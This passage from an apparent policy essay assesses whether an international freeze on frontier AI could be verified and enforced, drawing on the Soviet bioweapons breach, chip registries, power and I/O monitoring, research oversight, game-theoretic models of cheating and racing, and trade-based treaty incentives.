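The two explanations predicted different maps. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it, whereas a cloud of spores would have made people ill downwind. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to find out:

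1. They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead, and worked out where each patient had lived and worked.
2. They plotted the places where the patients had been during the day in early April. Most fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19.
3. They marked the villages where sheep and cows had died of anthrax. These lay on the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the city.
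4. They checked old weather records for days when the wind had blown along that line. It had done so on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

Meselson and colleagues (1994) concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that spores, possibly less than a gram, had escaped from the laboratory. Meselson had earlier found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible, after Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to defend it. Although he was a capable scientist, he was misled for years because he had only Soviet evidence. A brief check of weather records and victims' addresses might have corrected his view in 1979.

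Insiders revealed far more about the Soviet programme than the accident had. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect, he described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. Alibek, who helped to organise the deception, writes that the staff hid equipment and wasted as much of the visitors' time as they could. The experts left convinced that Pasechnik was right, but Soviet officials had still not admitted to the programme.

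Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In April 1992 he banned the offensive work, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. Russia then officially declared that the programme had run until March 1992. In September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to any non-military site at any time, with visits to military sites to follow, but the military visits never took place. Alibek defected to the United States that autumn. In recent years the US State Department has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme.

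Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### Why the kind of failure matters

| What was stopped | By whom | How long | Who did not comply | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
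| Making H5N1 spread between mammals | 39 flu researchers | 369 days | Nobody known | Enough countries had set safety conditions |
| Some gain-of-function work, 2014 | US government, as funder | Three years and two months | Disputes over what counted; labs with other funding were outside the rule | A new review policy |
| Dangerous gain-of-function work, 2025 | US government, as funder | Still in force | Reported signs of continued funding; private work is outside the rule | Awaiting guidance and reviews |
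| Heritable genome editing | National rules, with no global moratorium | Still in force in most countries | He Jiankui, a lone violator | Not ended |
| Making mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders, informally | Since 2024 | Nobody known | Not ended |
| Biological weapons | Treaty of 1972 | Still in force | The Soviet Union, in a covert breach | Not ended; Russia admitted the breach in 1992 |

A lone violator is the least of these problems for a pause, as long as governments want to enforce it. China could arrest He Jiankui because he lived there and the government disapproved of what he had done. His experiment needed little more than embryos, a fertility clinic and reagents that anyone in his field could buy, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre. It would be much harder for a rogue engineer to break a limit on compute than it was for He to break the rule on embryos, although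 a stolen model or an advance that needed few chips would change that.

A state outside the rule cannot be arrested, but other states know its position. They can offer it something, put pressure on it, or keep to the rule without it. The flu researchers also went ahead without countries that had not yet decided, but they did so to resume work rather than to maintain a pause. Biology has no good example of a state that openly refused a moratorium and then raced ahead, so it offers little evidence about what opponents of an AI pause fear most.

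A covert breach, unlike an open one, leaves the members who comply at a disadvantage they do not know about. The Soviet Union seems to have gained little from its breach, because it never used the weapons in a war and could not deter other states with weapons they did not know about. A secret AI programme could be worth far more, because a government could use the results for hacking, weapons design or further AI research without revealing how it got them. The temptation to cheat would therefore be stronger than it was in 1975.

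Suspicion also drove the Soviet programme. Alibek writes that he had always believed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found that they had been shut down. Inspections twenty years earlier might have shown the Soviet Union that there was no American programme to match, but they might not have made a difference. When Alibek got home, he says, his superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans. He resigned a few weeks later.

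## Whether a breach of an AI freeze could be detected

An AI freeze could have inspectors, unlike the germ weapons ban that the Soviet Union broke. They would need to know where the AI chips are, what the chips are doing and what researchers are working on.

In 2026 inspectors could probably catch a large forbidden training run in a data centre they were allowed to enter. They would have much more trouble finding a small undeclared data centre, or proving that nobody was doing forbidden research. Governments have barely started on the problem. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

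### Where the chips are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most thorough survey of the options. It covers how the United States and China could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because chips come from very few factories and are hard to find once they go missing.

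Each country would first declare its AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of the chips, and leave cameras to record whether any were later moved. The sample could be fairly small. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, checking 300 chosen at random would reveal the shortfall about 95% of the time.

None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring by itself. The obstacle is political, because foreign inspectors would be entering buildings that hold many commercial and military secrets.

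New chips would be relatively easy to track because few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at these companies' sites could follow every new chip to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today.

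Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which public sources link 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten very large clusters. Governments could trace more chips than outsiders who rely on public records, but nobody knows how many more.

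Future chips might report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version secure enough to use against a hostile government was at least two years away.

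### What satellites and electricity records show

A large AI data centre stands out mainly because of its cooling equipment. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten describe data centres of three sizes, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last two columns are based on the MIRI draft's estimate that 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

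| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on such a small building | About a day | About three years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Four months | 320 years |

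Satellites already work well for detecting data centres at the top of this range, and they need no country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

Satellites could do much to enforce a high compute ceiling but very little to enforce a low one. Two of the eight proposals compared set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, which a data centre too small for satellites to recognise would need more than three years to reach. The same data centre could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day.

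Electricity records help to narrow the search. An AI data centre, unlike an office, draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified, so somebody still has to visit to tell them apart. Utilities also have to hand over the records, and a cheating government could forbid them to.

Better algorithms make a breach harder to detect. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the 10,000-chip data centre that now needs three years to match a 10²⁷ run would need about 13 months next year, four months the year after and six weeks the year after that. Within a few years, satellites could no longer help to enforce the ceiling, unless the freeze also slowed research.

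Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits on computing power are lowered, searching for hidden data centres becomes ineffective sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known ones. A government that wants a freeze at some point therefore has good reason to start registering chips now, while a hidden cluster would still have to be large to matter.

### What the chips are doing

Most proposals would let companies go on running existing models for their customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to do so without looking at anyone's code:

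1. He clamped a sensor around a cable supplying current to one Nvidia H200, the H100's successor.
2. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which meant answering prompts or sitting idle.
3. He fitted a detector to those recordings alone, so that it would flag anything that looked different.
4. He then ran the detector on new recordings, some of which included training.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

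These results are excellent for one chip and a very small model. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though that rate is based on one alarm, which is far too few to establish it. Inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but somebody still has to show that this works. The method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work, which inspectors could make only with access to the owner's machines.

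A second approach would check the data centre's communications. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable leaving the building and reduce each message to a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the message changes. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the owner would keep the messages. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the owner to produce the matching messages in a secure facility, where a computer would rerun the work to see whether it gave the same results. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 of these checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

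The inspectors would never have to read the company's secrets, which removes one of the main objections to letting them in. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both governments trust "a tall order".

Trials are still small. The engineering firm Amodo, which lent Kimpson the H200, is building a pilot that reruns declared work on one rack of chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures too. Those failures will be useful because Amodo makes this equipment and is hopeful about it.

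Governments that could not wait for better verification tools could turn the chips off. An inspector can check that a machine has no power much more easily than they can check what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart make the broader point that more access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Governments could therefore already verify a strict freeze on known chips, but this would shut down services that millions of people use. Better tools would mainly reduce that disruption.

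### What researchers are working on

A freeze that restricts research has to check on people as well as machines. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help. Here are some of the main ones:

| Measure | What it could catch | What it would miss | How intrusive | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects with staff who object | Small, loyal teams | Very little | The US financial regulator offers them for fraud |
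| Interviews with researchers | People who will talk, and inconsistent accounts | Projects whose staff nobody has identified | Moderate | Chemical weapons inspectors may do this |
| Resident auditors | Forbidden work at a declared company | Work anywhere else | High, because outsiders see daily work | In US nuclear plants since 1978; AI companies have promised embedded evaluators |
| Automated review of code | Forbidden experiments in a declared company's code | Work on undeclared machines | High, though software could hide the code from human inspectors | Ordinary code checkers exist, but need adapting |
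| Monitoring of staff computers | Forbidden work on company devices | Work on other devices | Very high | Common inside companies, but not under outside inspectors |
| Review before publication | Dangerous results before they spread | Work that nobody plans to publish | High, because officials can suppress research | Exists for nuclear secrets and some patents |
| International search warrants | Evidence at a suspected site | Sites that nobody suspects | High but occasional | Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar right, never used |
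| National intelligence | Unusual hiring, spending, building and communications | Small projects with few outward signs | High, often without the target's knowledge | In routine use |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks would be best for monitoring declared companies. Whistleblowing is also among the least intrusive measures and one of the easiest to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

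Intelligence agencies have helped to verify arms control since the 1970s. The nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them. But agencies can miss real weapons programmes or report ones that do not exist. American and British intelligence wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A similar mistake could end an AI freeze that everybody was obeying.

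Small experiments are the biggest gap in detection. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations behave differently at different scales. A secret team would therefore eventually need a large cluster to find out which of its ideas worked. Inspectors could review training on large declared clusters for methods not previously disclosed. This would make the results of small-scale research much harder to use, though it would not stop the research itself.

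AI could weaken some of these checks. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI may do much or all of the research. Copies of a model don't resign in protest, or defect as Vladimir Pasechnik did during a trip to France. A secret project might need only a handful of trusted people, where the Soviet one needed tens of thousands. On the other hand, far fewer people would object to constant surveillance of an AI agent than of a scientist.

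Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Algorithms would still improve slowly, so the compute limit would eventually have to fall. He also warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive measures for political repression. That is a good reason to get as much assurance as possible from monitoring chips before starting to monitor people.

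### How soon inspectors would have to find a breach

Finding a breach does little good if it is too late to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a follower that needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This follower can also represent a country that agrees to pause and then secretly resumes. Each month it closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap by copying the leader, and its own research adds to that progress as it gets more compute.

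The model assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, even while both countries comply. The frontier doesn't move, so a project that starts later has more chips and can reach it sooner. If the follower starts cheating after a year, it needs only 8.6 months to reach the frontier. An inspection system that took ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

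The model also asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side finds out in time, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side finds out in time. Cheating is no better than obeying when

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5,

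which means *p* has to be at least 32%.

Suppose monitoring finds a breach at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of finding one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383. To reach that chance within 12 months, *m* has to be 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring at this rate reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, or 0.86. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so both still gain 0.64. The same calculation gives the other rows.

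| Month in which cheating starts | Months until the follower draws level | Cost of monitoring to each country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9, after which both governments would rather race than pay for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after finding a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

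This makes a five-year pause like the one in Plan A look hard to sustain. The paper doesn't calculate when cooperation would end in that case, but says that whether it lasted long enough would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety research. The closest case it calculates is a six-year pause in a world where AI advances more slowly. Cooperation there lasts until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with matched safety research. On these numbers, a five-year agreement would lose its support less than halfway through.

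The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that compute quadruples every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the dates would come later. If the rivals were more equal, the dates would come sooner. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the paper's usual monitoring cost.

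The mechanism is much more convincing than the dates. A freeze on training gets easier to break profitably as compute grows. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking, which is a strong argument for including chip factories in the freeze.

The detection rate that deters cheating in the model is also lower than many supporters of a halt would accept. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that mainly fears falling behind might accept those odds, but MIRI would not, because it thinks one successful breach could kill everyone. To catch 90% of breaches in time, even at the start, each country would have to devote about 5.2 to monitoring, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

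### Are chips easier to watch than germs?

Supporters of a treaty can argue that a frontier training run would be harder to hide than a biological weapons program. A weapons program can regrow a culture from a few surviving bacteria, and the Soviet Union could use the same tanks for vaccines or weapons. Chips do not multiply, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them from a few known factories, along with as much power as a town.

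Sceptics reply that chips are as ambiguous as tanks, because the same machine can answer a student's question or train a banned model. Cankaya and colleagues consider compute more dual-use than fissile material or even the tools for making DNA. Scher judges that AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because only its chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint.

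Supporters of a freeze are right that training runs as large as today's biggest could be detected, but sceptics are right that banned research would be hard to detect. Detecting a breach will become harder as algorithms improve. A freeze that began with a complete chip registry would be far easier to verify than the germ weapons ban, but one that began after several more years of algorithmic progress and unrecorded chip sales might not be.

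The Soviet case gives a rough idea of how much better detection would have to be. Pasechnik's defection was the only decisive disclosure in fourteen and a half years (174 months). Under the model, a pause would require one every 31 months at the start and one every 15 months two years later. Intelligence agencies working alone might not manage that, but inspectors with cameras, sensors and a list of chips have a much better chance.

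### A trial inspection

American and Chinese researchers, among others, have begun comparing verification methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses human oversight, technical proof and checks built into the infrastructure, and concludes that all three need more testing.

Amodo suggests as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They wanted to know if their instruments could show whether a blast exceeded the limit in a treaty signed in 1974. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

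For AI, the United States and China could each offer one working data centre with several thousand chips:

1. The host declares its chips, and the visitors check a random sample.
2. The visitors install sensors and record the permitted work.
3. Over six months, the host starts 60 forbidden training runs of different sizes, at times known only to the host and a neutral referee.
4. The visitors report every run they detect, and the referee counts the misses, the false alarms and the time each detection took.
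5. The host's security staff try to establish whether the visitors learned anything they should not have.

If the visitors caught all 60 runs, the true miss rate would very probably be below 5%. A few false alarms a month would be tolerable, but a few an hour would make the system useless.

This would settle whether inspectors can monitor a data centre they know about. To learn whether inspectors could find the others, the two governments would have to combine their factory, customs and sales records and try to account for the million or so chips that cannot be traced through public sources. The number still missing would roughly limit the size of any hidden cluster. If 10,000 chips were missing, the governments could for now enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not MIRI's much lower one. If several hundred thousand were missing, inspectors could vouch only for the data centres they had seen,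 and Amodei would be right to doubt that democracies could verify an ambitious deal.

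## What states gain by staying outside, and what agreements have done about it

A state that stays out of an AI freeze has no commitments for inspectors to verify. It can buy chips, hire researchers whose work the members have banned, and train models openly. The members can only try to reduce what it gains from staying out.

### Two governments and a choice

Suppose two governments each choose whether to pause or race, and an AI catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both pause, each gets 6. If one races alone and avoids a catastrophe, it gets 10, because it ends up far ahead. Let *q* be the chance that racing causes a catastrophe. The lone racer can then expect 10 × (1 − *q*), so a government should answer a pause with a pause only if

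6 > 10 × (1 − *q*),

which means *q* has to exceed 0.4.

The game's other two values are also invented. If there is no catastrophe, each government gets 5 when both race, and a government that pauses while its rival races gets 2.

| What a government and its rival do | Expected payoff | If *q* is 0.1 | If *q* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | 10 × (1 − *q*) | 9 | 5 |
| Both pause | 6 | 6 | 6 |
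| Both race | 5 × (1 − *q*) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 2 × (1 − *q*) | 1.8 | 1 |

When the risk is 10%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 4.5, although both would get 6 if they paused. When the risk is 50%, it is a stag hunt, in which each government wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Two governments in a stag hunt mainly need to trust each other, but trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma because each would take advantage of it.

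Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe would make this a prisoner's dilemma, while MIRI's much gloomier view would make it a stag hunt. People therefore disagree about whether a treaty could work partly because they disagree about *q*. But the 40% threshold depends on the payoffs. A government that valued a joint pause at 9 would keep to it at any risk above 10%.

Once a government is sure that its rival will race, the size of the risk no longer affects its choice. Its expected gain is 5 × (1 − *q*) from racing and 2 × (1 − *q*) from pausing, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the AI race on this effect, and the players in it race however severe the catastrophe would be.

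That conclusion depends on the second racer adding little danger. If its entry raised the risk from 10% to more than 64%, a state would do better to stay out even if its rival was racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race too.

Suppose the governments have agreed to pause and *q* is 0.1. A government that races anyway can expect 9 if it isn't caught and 3 if it is. If the chance of being caught is *p*, its expected payoff is 9 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p*, which is less than the 6 it can expect from pausing only when *p* exceeds 50%. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating, because a cheat there risks losing about twice what it could gain, while here the possible loss and gain are equal.

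A state that openly stays outside is certain to be noticed, so its *p* is already 1. The outcome then depends on whether the members can really bring its payoff down from 9 to below 6.

The two governments in this game are identical, know and agree on the risk, and choose only once. Real governments would disagree about the risk, and a leader facing an election might care more about the next two years than about either payoff. Governments would also face this choice repeatedly, which helps cooperation because each can punish the other later. The most serious simplification is that *q* is fixed, when in practice it depends on how careful the racers are.

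### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams choose how much risk to take. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team hates losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

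Take *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

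| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row, so outsiders are a concern even if none is likely to win. The model probably overstates the danger from weak outsiders, because it draws every team's capability from the same range. An outsider that is years behind would put little pressure on the leaders.

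The last column implies that openness is dangerous, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back when their capabilities are hidden from each other. The two results are compatible because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can choose to go slowly, an option that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't have. Governments that shared information about their AI would therefore find it easier to keep a pause, but might race more recklessly if it collapsed. Fudenberg and Koh also found that low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out, much as in the game above.

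### Refrigerators, nerve gas and the bomb

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken over the members' markets. The protocol therefore banned members from buying the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and an amendment banned exports to non-members starting in 1993. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt.

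The economist Scott Barrett analysed these trade measures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). An outsider loses little trade when the treaty has few members, but it loses more each time another country joins, until it is better off joining regardless of what its government thinks about ozone. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.05 in trade for every member. With 40 members it loses 2 and stays out, but with 80 it would lose 4, so it joins. Barrett thought the threat to restrict trade was believable because the restrictions helped the members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad.

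Trade measures did not persuade China and India to join, and both held out for money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also restricts trade with outsiders. Members may never send them the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents. Since 2000 the convention has also banned trade with them in a second group of chemicals. Members can export a third group, which industry uses in bulk, to outsiders only after getting a written promise about how the chemicals will be used. American chemical companies feared losing up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to ratify. The United States joined four days before the convention took effect.

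Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and in return could share in peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues note that most people credit the treaty with keeping down the number of nuclear states, but it didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the weapons.

| Treaty | Members | Who stayed out, and why |
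|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Every UN member state | Nobody now |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 by 2025 | Egypt, which points to Israel's nuclear weapons; Israel, which signed but has not ratified and cites threats from its neighbours; North Korea, which probably has a stockpile; South Sudan, which has been slow to join |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 | India, which objects that five states may keep their weapons; Pakistan, which will not join without India; Israel, which does not confirm that it has any; South Sudan |

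North Korea is missing from the last row because its status is disputed. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, but Finke points out that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Pressure on the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty faded whenever a powerful member wanted something from them. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it needed help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on supplying states without full inspections. India kept its weapons and got most of the nuclear trade that treaty members had received in return for forgoing them.

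Trade measures worked best when states outside an agreement wanted what it banned for commercial reasons. A country that wanted CFCs could buy substitutes, and its security didn't depend on having CFCs. Most of the states that refused to join the weapons treaties were worried about an enemy. Some governments want frontier AI for commercial reasons and others want it for security. Denying them chips will probably do much more to persuade a government that wants a software industry than one that fears invasion.

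The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also have to meet a higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which four more nuclear-armed states in half a century is a fairly good record. The same record would be a disaster for their treaty, because they consider a superintelligence built by a single outsider comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

### What members could withhold and offer

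The MIRI draft would allow only members to own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, *Chips for Peace*, similarly combines domestic regulation, widely shared benefits and a joint refusal to supply outsiders, according to Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

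Members can combine chip denial with benefits to make joining worthwhile. In the game with a 10% risk, an outsider racing alone expects 9 and a member gets 6. Denial alone would have to cut the outsider's prize from 10 to below 6.7. If denial cut it only to 8, the outsider would expect 7.2, and benefits worth 1.5 would make joining slightly better by raising the member's payoff to 7.5.

Members would find a chip embargo harder to maintain than the ban on CFC trade, because the CFC ban protected their own companies from competition, while an embargo would cost their chip companies sales. A freeze would also leave members with chips they could no longer use for training, just as outsiders were offering high prices for them. But governments would have only a handful of chip makers to watch.

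Outsiders might also see the arrangement as a trick to keep them behind. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Freezing AI at today's level would likewise preserve an American lead. Members could make the freeze fairer by giving poorer countries cheap access to existing models, though this would not satisfy a government that wants its own models.

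A treaty can also protect the first states to join by not taking effect until the important ones have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the treaty takes effect only once both governments ratify it, each chooses between 6 with a treaty and 4.5 without one. Neither can get the 9 by refusing, because the other would then be free to race. Ratifying is therefore the better choice, although each will still be tempted to cheat later.

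A treaty can press certain states to join by requiring them to ratify it before it comes into force, but this works only for those states and gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not come into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea are among the 44, and none of them has even signed it. An AI treaty might therefore name only the United States, China and the few countries that dominate the chip supply, and use trade measures and benefits to persuade other states to join.

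An outsider could still end the agreement for all its members. Finke based his four-month notice period on the case of a non-member that has been far behind, obtains enough chips to match the treaty's limit and starts to build. He wants members to have time to leave and stay ahead. Being able to leave would reassure governments thinking of joining, but it also means one determined outsider could restart the race.

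### Sabotage and force

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power might lose everything if a rival alone reached superintelligence, so it would sabotage the rival's project before then, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing the data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects its project to be attacked has little reason to start one.

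The nuclear comparison has an important weakness. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everybody can see, but under MAIM a government would have to strike first, at something it only suspected. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem" in 2025. A government might miss a real project through overconfidence or bomb a harmless data centre out of nervousness. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued the same year that deterrence would need earlier and clearer red lines, because an AI that was rapidly improving itself might leave no time to decide.

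Bombing can also make a programme harder to find. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret effort to build nuclear weapons. An AI project would be easier to move than a reactor, since a copy of the model could survive on another continent.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that governments may be tempted to sabotage one another with or without a doctrine, so they would be safer agreeing beforehand on what would provoke an attack. That is reasonable, but it makes sabotage a poor substitute for a treaty, because governments would still have to define a forbidden project and find ways to detect one, which is most of the work of negotiating a freeze.

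A safer threat against a strong rival is that members will resume their own development. In the game, a government that keeps pausing while its rival races gets 1.8, and one that resumes gets 4.5, so the rival should believe the threat. Against a small outsider, the same threat would be excessive, and sanctions or an embargo would make more sense.

### Outsiders other than China

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, with several of the programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford a frontier model today. The states that matter most are those that make the necessary chips, can pay for them or cannot be forced to give them up.

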